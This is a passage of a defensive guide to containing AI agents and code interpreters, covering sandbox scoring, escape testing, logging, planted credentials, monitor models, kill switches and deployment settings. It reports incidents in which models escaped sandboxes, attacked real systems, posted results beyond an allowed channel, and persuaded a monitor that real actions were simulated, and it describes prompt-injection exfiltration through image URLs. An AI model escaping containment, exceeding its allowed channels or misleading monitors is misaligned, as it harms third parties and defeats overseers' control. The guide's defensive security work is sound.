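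SandboxEval is a good starting point, but an operator should extend it. To avoid damage, Rabin and colleagues inferred possible file changes from access rights and replaced dangerous operations with milder ones. They also recorded a test as "denied" if it failed to return the expected result, so a faulty test could look like a working defence. An operator can run the real operations on a spare host.

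The 51 tests also don't cover the metadata address, processes that outlive a session or leaks between customers. Rabin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which files uploaded in one session of OpenAI's sandbox were accessible from another. Finding that kind of flaw requires running two test sandboxes at the same time, planting a file in one and searching for it from the other.

### Scoring a sandbox by layer

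An operator who wants to rent a sandbox may need to compare products before testing any. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by georgebuilds, offers a scheme for this, with two scores for each of seven layers of defence.

Strength is scored from 0 to 4. A control that the code can ignore gets 1, one that other software enforces gets 2, and one that the kernel enforces gets 3. A 4 means the target of the attack doesn't exist inside the sandbox. Granularity is scored from 0 to 3, where 1 is an on/off switch and 3 is a separate rule for each resource. The scheme also lists the systems each product runs on.

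The table shows the published scores of two products, with strength first and granularity second. A dash means the product doesn't cover the layer.

| Layer | Question | E2B | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host? | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Resource limits | Can it exhaust processor, memory or disk? | 4, 2 | – |
| Files | What can it read, write or delete? | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |
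| Network | What can it talk to? | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Credentials | Can it see or leak secrets? | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Actions | Can it perform destructive operations? | – | 2, 3 |
| Logs | Can the operator see what it did? | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Scoring each layer separately keeps a strong layer from hiding a weak one. E2B gets the top strength score for its microVM but only 1 for credentials, because code can read secrets stored as environment variables. The scheme also links the layers to seven threats. According to TechRadar, a product counts as protected against data theft only if its strength is at least 2 for files, network and credentials. Neither product in the table meets that rule on its own.

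georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. This can overstate the protection, because the stronger product may not cover every route. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, for instance, restricts shell commands but not the agent's own file tools.

The scores also depend on the accuracy of the information behind them, and TechRadar found that nearly all of the scheme's scores for 26 products came from documentation rather than tests. Anyone who had scored the first version of Claude Cowork from Anthropic's description would have rated its file boundary highly, even though the Mac version shared the whole disk with the virtual machine. The scheme is a first version and is still awaiting review by other developers. The project also supplies a program that tests a real sandbox, and the program's results deserve more weight than the published scores.

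TechRadar identified two further gaps. No layer covers what to do after containment fails, such as stopping the agent or replacing stolen credentials. The log layer scores whether records exist and how hard they are to alter, but not how quickly a warning reaches a human.

### An open connection that nobody knew about

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its tests of Claude's hacking skill had been connected to the internet. Each test gave Claude a fictional scenario and asked it to break into another machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside partner that supplied the test environments, had left the connection open. According to Anthropic, neither company knew.

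Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The affected runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough that live monitoring could have caught them.

Anthropic began looking only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. Anthropic's September assessment adds a fourth, which dates from January. The first search had missed a set of transcripts that also came from environments with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet use and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases of similar severity.

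Anthropic acknowledged that checking every internet path before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Trying to connect to a public server from each environment would probably have been enough to reveal it.

The models' own statements could not replace such a check. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In July Anthropic concluded from the models' written reasoning that they believed they were in a simulation, but in September it said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

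Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It now requires its outside testers to verify the sandbox before every evaluation and to write network limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. If a claim turns out to be false, the model has a reason to doubt that anything it sees is real.

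### Letting a model attack the sandbox

Fixed checks cover only the escape routes someone thought to test. Anthropic therefore asks its testing partners to have the model look for weaknesses too, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to get out. A human supervises closely, the environment has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. The model is instructed to stop and report if it succeeds.

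In October 2026, OpenAI said that agents attacking its training environment had found flaws in almost every service OpenAI had left reachable, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The agents also found flaws in virtual-machine software, which have since been patched, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

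A team from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute has built a benchmark that measures how well models can break out of deliberately weakened containers.

If an attacking model fails, the operator learns only that this model didn't find a way out in the time it had. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, a model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. According to OpenAI, the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub as well. A ten-minute test would have missed that flaw. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company now tests its containment continuously with teams of its strongest models. A smaller operator could run a long attack whenever a much stronger model becomes available and add a permanent test for each flaw it finds.

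### What to record, and from where

Some flaws will get past every test, so the operator also needs to notice when code does something unusual. Useful records for each session include the programs it started, the files it opened or changed, its connections and name lookups (including refused ones), its package requests and its resource use. The operator's server should also keep every command the model proposed and the output it received.

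Sandboxed code must not be able to change the logs of its activity, so a program outside the sandbox should write them. OpenAI advises developers to keep transcripts of agents' activity in write-once storage, which prevents tampering and accidental edits, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Logs can also expose customers' data. To limit this, the operator can delete command outputs after a few weeks and often needs to record only the destination, time and size of network traffic.

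How much the operator can see depends on the sandbox's boundary. Security software on the host can monitor each program and file in a container, and gVisor's Sentry can record the system calls it handles. With a microVM, the operator sees from the host only a single process that reads disk blocks and sends network packets.

Companies' security software couldn't see inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine because such software monitors a computer through the computer's own operating system, and Cowork's programs ran under a different one.

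An operator can install a monitoring program inside the microVM, but code that becomes root there can switch it off or feed it false information. Records made at the network filter, the package mirror and the operator's server are out of the code's reach but contain less detail. Using both makes sense, as does raising an alarm if the monitor goes silent during an active session.

Even a complete log can fail to reveal an attack. Anthropic points out that when a planted instruction leads an agent to send data through a permitted service, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this adds delay.

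### Planted secrets and automated reviewers

A planted secret is a fake credential that no legitimate task needs. The operator might leave a false token for the online shop in a configuration file and program the credential broker to raise an alarm if anything tries to use it. The alarm is simple to build and rarely goes off by accident. A model exploring its workspace may open the file innocently, so using the token is a much stronger warning sign than reading it. A planted secret only catches code that looks for credentials, so it would miss a program that copies the revenue figures directly.

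A second model can review the agent's actions to catch less obvious misuse. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this in several steps. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token. If they find something suspicious, other models examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents may read the full transcript before alerting a human. An operator who rents a model can't inspect its internal activity but can still have another model review the commands and results.

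The reviewer should not rely too heavily on the agent's explanations. When Anthropic tested monitors on its own incidents, the new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. A newer set that reads the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The network traffic could have shown that the connections were real.

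### How long it takes to stop

Detecting a problem does little good if nobody stops the agent. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got around its sandbox's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a human began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the automatic stop failed, which caused confusion over whether the run should stop. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later.

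*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central stop control that OpenAI introduced in November. Every research job gets an identification number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If someone has ordered the job to stop, the engine refuses the request. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request.

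OpenAI chose this point because researchers write and often change the code for their own jobs, so a stop command inside that code might not work. All requests for model output pass through a few central programs. The company also continually searches for jobs that bypass the system, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* ("OpenAI can now cut off any experiment with its models in 35 seconds").

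| Step | Published time |
|---|---|
| From escape to alert, when OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors | About 30 minutes |
| From internet access to alert, September incident | Within 15 minutes |
| From alert to human review, September incident | 3 minutes |
| From a concern to an alert, OpenAI's target | 30 minutes |
| From a serious alert to a pause, if staff can't show it is false | 30 minutes |
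| From stop order to the end of model output, Control Room | At most 35 seconds |

In the replay, the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to intervene. But sending a stolen 1-megabyte spreadsheet takes only a tenth of a second at 10 megabytes per second, so monitoring can't replace the closed network for the chart service.

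CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. The job's own process may also keep running after it loses access to the model. This matters a great deal for a code interpreter, because a program the model has already started can run without it. The chart service's stop control therefore has to refuse further model calls, close the session's network access, revoke its tokens and stop the container or microVM from the host. To investigate, the operator can pause the microVM and save an encrypted snapshot before deleting the microVM.

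A release test should cover this control too. The test program can use the planted token while the operator measures how long the alert takes to arrive and how long the last process takes to stop. In OpenAI's September run, the monitor and the human both responded quickly but the automatic stop still failed, which is a good reason to test the whole sequence.

### What false alarms cost

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. False alarms also take up staff time and interrupt work. OpenAI has not published how many of its stops were mistaken or how often it has used Control Room.

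A monitor with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alerts, because attacks are rare. Suppose the chart service has 20,000 sessions a day and two of them are hostile. A monitor that catches 90% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest ones would produce about 100 false alerts a day and, on average, 1.8 real ones. A person who took ten minutes to review each alert would spend nearly 17 hours a day on the false ones.

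Reviewers who see many false alerts may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

The right response depends partly on how much harm an unnecessary stop would do. In the chart service, an honest user would lose a minute and have to upload the spreadsheet again, so the server can stop a session automatically when it uses a planted token or tries to reach the metadata address. The server can hold off on weaker signs, such as unusually high memory use, until several appear together. A coding agent might lose days of work, so pausing it is better than deleting its environment.

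An automatic stop should normally affect only the session that triggered it. If one alarm could shut down the whole service, any user could take it offline by setting off the alarm on purpose.

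## What should be in place before the agent is opened to the public?

A stop control helps only after something has gone wrong, so the operator should choose the other settings before the chart service opens to the public. Most of these choices follow from the fact that anyone can make the service run a program, and that drawing a chart needs only the uploaded file.

### The chart service's configuration

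The operator in this example rents virtual machines from a cloud provider. On physical servers, a microVM for each session would replace gVisor, and the rest would stay the same.

| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A gVisor sandbox for each session, without root privileges or a GPU, on hosts that run nothing else | Code has to defeat gVisor and then the host's kernel, and would find no company database there |
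| Base image | Read-only, with Python, pandas, openpyxl and Matplotlib; rebuilt weekly from a lock file with hashes | Every session starts with the same tested software |
| Packages | No installation during a session; at each rebuild, only releases at least three days old, except urgent security fixes | A stranger's code gets in only if the operator selects it |
| Network | None, including name lookups and the metadata address; exchange rates arrive as a file | Code can't send data out or attack other sites |
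| Files | A copy of the upload in a writable workspace; the server collects only an ordinary image file | Code can't damage the original or leave a file that the server later runs |
| Credentials | None in the sandbox; the key for the model stays on the operator's server | Code can't steal or misuse a key it never receives |
| Session limits | 1 core, 2 GiB of memory, 128 processes, 1 GiB of disk, 60 seconds per program, 20,000 characters of output | One program can't crash other sessions |
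| User limits | Two sessions at once, 10 core-minutes a day, a token budget per request, a daily cap on all free accounts together | Abuse has a known maximum cost |
| Lifetime | A new sandbox for each conversation and each later upload; deletion after 5 idle minutes | Monday's changes can't affect Tuesday's chart |
| Logs | Commands, outputs, refused connections and resource use, recorded outside the sandbox; outputs deleted after 30 days | Code can't alter the record, and customers' data doesn't pile up |
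| Stop control | Refuses further model calls and kills the sandbox from the host; an attempt to reach the metadata address triggers it for that session | A program that is already running doesn't need the model |

The short lifetime makes returning users wait for a reload, but it also makes hosts easy to patch, because a host empties soon after it stops accepting new sessions. Even a large company can neglect patching. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that OpenAI rebuilt its package mirror in July without fixing a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks.

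Data can still leak through the user's browser, which is outside the sandbox and, unlike the chart program, has a network connection. If the web page displays the model's reply with formatting, a planted instruction could make the reply include a remote image whose address contains revenue figures, and the browser would send those figures when it loaded the image. The page should therefore show replies as plain text, without links or remote images. In *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents*, the developer Velida similarly warns that a health-data agent's raw tool results are harmless on a server but could run as code in a web page.

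### What the controls do about each source of harm

| Source of harm | Controls that stop it | Controls that limit the damage | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Closed network (attacks on other sites); separate sandboxes without credentials (ordinary attempts to read other customers' files) | gVisor and dedicated hosts (escapes); session and user limits (wasted computing) | Unknown flaws in gVisor and the kernel; abuse through many accounts |
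| Planted instruction | Closed network and plain-text replies (sending figures to a stranger) | New sandbox for each upload (lasting changes); token budget (endless tool calls) | A wrong chart |
| Hostile package | Ban on installation (packages the model picks) | Waiting period (hostile releases in the image); closed network and no credentials (theft by such a release) | A hostile release that nobody detects within three days |
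| The model's own error | Copy of the upload (loss of the user's file) | Memory limit and timeout (runaway programs) | A wrong chart |

Closing the network doesn't prevent a malicious user from seeing what the program finds, because that user receives its output directly. The main protection against this attacker is keeping other people's data out of the sandbox.

A malicious package release in the image would reach every session until the next rebuild. The operator should check the lock file against new malware reports each day and keep the previous image so that a rollback takes minutes.

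None of the settings in the table ensures that a chart is correct. The operator's staff can write a fixed program that counts the rows and adds up the revenue column in a second, clean sandbox. If the model's chart shows $2,000 and the fixed program calculates $2,500, the page can display both numbers so that the user has a reason to look again. The fixed program will also raise false alarms, for example on files with a total row.

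### If money or time is short

If the model's programs run on the web server, the operator should move them elsewhere first, because any user could read the server's keys and other customers' files. The quickest way is to rent a hosted interpreter with a closed network, such as Anthropic's code execution tool.

If each session already has its own sandbox without credentials, the next step is to block the sandbox's network access. This usually takes one setting and helps against planted instructions, hostile packages, and users who want to attack other sites. The operator should confirm that the setting also blocks DNS lookups.

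The third control to put in place is a spending cap that automatically stops new free sessions. It comes before any monitoring that needs staff to read alerts. Automated reviewers can wait because, on a service this closed, they would mostly detect attempts that the other controls already block.

### A developer's laptop

The user of a coding agent on a laptop is rarely the attacker, so the developer can drop the budgets for strangers and the separation between customers. But the laptop holds much more to steal or damage, including login keys, cloud credentials and other projects. The agent also needs a network connection to fetch code and install dependencies.

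The developer should run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, with a clone of one project and no access to the home folder. The network rules can allow the model provider, a package mirror with a waiting period, and the project's Git host. The Git token should work for one repository only, and a human should review the agent's changes before they leave the container. Anthropic publishes an example container that is suitable for unattended work because its firewall blocks every destination not on an approved list.

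Anthropic's lighter alternative, the sandbox runtime, wraps the entire agent in the operating system's process sandbox. It blocks writes to Git hooks and several other start-up files, but on Linux it builds the list of blocked files only at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent clones later. Claude Code also needs to write to its own configuration folder, where a hijacked session could leave a hook that runs outside the sandbox next time. The developer has to block those paths separately. If the settings file is missing, the runtime starts anyway with its defaults, so a successful start doesn't prove that the developer's rules are active.

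For stricter needs, Anthropic recommends gVisor or a virtual machine, and a proxy that decrypts traffic.

A list of pre-approved commands is a poor substitute for these boundaries. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a flaw in Cursor that let an attacker alter the agent's environment so that approved commands such as `git branch` ran the attacker's code. The list made the attack easier because Cursor ran those commands without requiring the user's approval.

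A company with many developers also has to enforce its choice of sandbox. Claude Code can enforce only its built-in shell sandbox, through company-managed settings. To make everyone use a container, the company needs device-management software that stops Claude Code from running anywhere else. Whichever option the company picks, prompts and the files that Claude reads still go to the model provider.

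When time is short, a developer should first block the agent's access to the home folder and the keys in it. They can then tighten the network rules as they learn which sites the project needs.

### A company agent that reaches internal databases

An internal version of the chart service might answer employees' questions from the company's sales and customer databases. Strangers can't open a session, but the agent can read data that could do serious harm if exposed. If it connects through one account with broad access, an employee who is allowed to see only the northern region's data could use the agent to see the other regions' data too.

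CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, separates what an agent can reach from what it may do there. In its example, a gym's agent had permission to call a booking function, but nothing limited whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying everything the agent does to a person, an action, a resource and a condition.

The company can put a broker between the agent and the database. The broker runs each query with the rights of the employee who asked, on a read-only copy of the database, and places the result in the sandbox as a file. The sandbox still has no network connection. Velida's health-data agent keeps such queries narrow with tools that accept only valid dates, cover at most 365 days per request and return at most 50 records per page. Velida also notes that all the agent's sessions share one cache, which is acceptable for a single user but could give one employee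 another's results. The company should store cached results separately for each employee.

The database agent reaches the limit of what Meta's Rule of Two allows without human approval just by reading the database, which contains both private data and untrusted messages from customers. The company should therefore leave out web search and outgoing email, or have an employee approve each use. Changing records also needs approval. Anthropic similarly notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that writes to live systems.

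Outside tools need caution even after the company has checked them, because the owner of a remote tool can later change how it behaves. Anthropic therefore advises trying unreviewed tools with fake data first. It also warns against trusting a sub-agent's report more than other tool output, because the sub-agent may have read a planted instruction.

The first control to add here is the read-only account limited to the employee's own rights, because a stronger sandbox would not stop the agent from running a query that the database accepts.

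### What official guidance asks for

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation, publishes two lists of security risks relevant to public agents. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that prompt injection is still first on the newest list for applications built on language models. Practitioners' votes determined 75% of the ranking, and data from 6,639 recorded incidents determined the rest. The project's leaders advise developers to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the system so that nothing important breaks when that happens.

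For models with tools and memory, they refer developers to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) developed with more than 100 experts and published in December 2025. Its fifth entry concerns unexpected code execution, and Velida quotes its guidelines. OWASP tells developers to:

- run code in sandboxed containers, never as root, with strict limits that include the network;
- block packages with known vulnerabilities;
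- give each session its own environment with minimal rights;
- restrict file access to one working folder where possible;
- require human approval for runs with elevated rights.

The chart service meets the first four, and it has no elevated runs to approve. Two other recommendations fit code interpreters badly. OWASP says to ban `eval`, a function that runs text as a program, but that is what a code interpreter is for. It also suggests sandboxes such as mcp-run-python, the Pyodide tool that Pydantic archived a month after the list appeared.

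The guidelines set no figures for "strict limits" and don't help an operator choose between an ordinary container, gVisor and a microVM. A service could follow them and still leak data through name lookups or an approved website. A more recent guide, OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (10 November 2026), covers runtime protection, package supply chains and testing.

National cybersecurity agencies give broader advice in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which CISA (2026) issued on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the agencies recommend building in security controls from the start and beginning with lower-risk tasks. *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic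 AI* (2026) reports a stricter recommendation, never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. To meet that standard, the database agent would need its broker.

NIST, the US standards institute, maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must apply to their systems. It is writing supplements for single agents and for groups of agents, which Vaughan expected in June 2026 to appear between late 2026 and 2027 (*The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). For coding agents, Vaughan interprets the existing least-privilege rule as calling for limited file access, network restrictions and separate permissions for each tool. As TechRadar points out, neither NIST nor OWASP provides a way to score a particular sandbox.

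All of this is advice for a private operator, even where OWASP writes "require" or "ban". Data-protection law is binding, and it applies because sales files often contain customers' names and addresses. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a service that handles such data for a shop must provide security appropriate to the risk. After a breach, the service must inform the shop without undue delay, and the shop generally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the regulator. The operator should therefore be able to tell quickly from its logs which shops had files on an affected host.

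### How far to rely on containment

Anthropic designs the environment's limits first and shapes the model's behaviour second. Its best evidence for this order comes from the phishing exercise and the upload through its own API, where defences in the model had nothing unusual to detect. A rule that blocks a connection works the same way whether an attacker, a user or the model caused the attempt. Such limits also let the agent work with less supervision, and standard sandboxing software has proved reliable across Anthropic's products.

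But a sound sandbox can be set up badly, as researchers showed with Cowork's shared disk two months after Anthropic published this argument.

OpenAI concluded in November that it should "not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models". One argument for this is that a sandbox is software, and models are getting better at finding software flaws. Olson, in *OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face*, compares the model to a prisoner who specialises in picking locks. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who found that GPT-5.6-Cyber defeated an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The tester blamed the amount of code exposed to attack, which even a virtual display increases.

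OpenAI's position also rests on an agent's need for access to other systems to be useful, which better software wouldn't change. OpenAI lets employees connect its models to Slack, internal code and more of the internet, and then relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. A network rule can permit messages to Slack, but it can't determine whether a message is harmful. Willison (2026) quotes Green's concern that a worm could spread this way. Personal agents that read email and shared documents could pass on hostile instructions, much as OpenAI's agents passed notes through the package mirror.

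The chief executive of Coder, writing in TechRadar, blames poor construction, and Green's account supports this view. An OpenAI team saw an agent posting on the message board in late May and did nothing. The September escape also began with a configuration error, this time in DNS, according to Business Today. Pirch and colleagues found that established operating-system techniques could fix many of the flaws in the four open-source agents they studied. If ordinary security work was missing, these incidents are weak evidence of how well a carefully built sandbox would perform.

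But OpenAI's agents also used previously unknown flaws. Pirch and colleagues concluded that running such agents securely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration, and that some of their capabilities are insecure by design. OpenAI, with all its resources, made serious configuration errors in both July and September, so a smaller operator should expect to make some too. Even Coder's chief executive wants automatic stop controls, backed by safety officers who can shut a system down by hand.

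Much of the disagreement arises because each side has a different kind of agent in mind. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* cautions that its research settings differ from those of its customers, partly because models in development may not have finished their safety training. The chart service uses a released model and gives its code no network access or credentials, so it can rely mainly on containment and use monitoring to check that the containment works. The database agent could do most of its potential harm through queries it is allowed to run, so narrow permissions, monitoring and human approval matter more there.

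If attackers gained models that could regularly break gVisor, the chart service's operator would need a second boundary, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer with gVisor inside it, and each chart would cost more.
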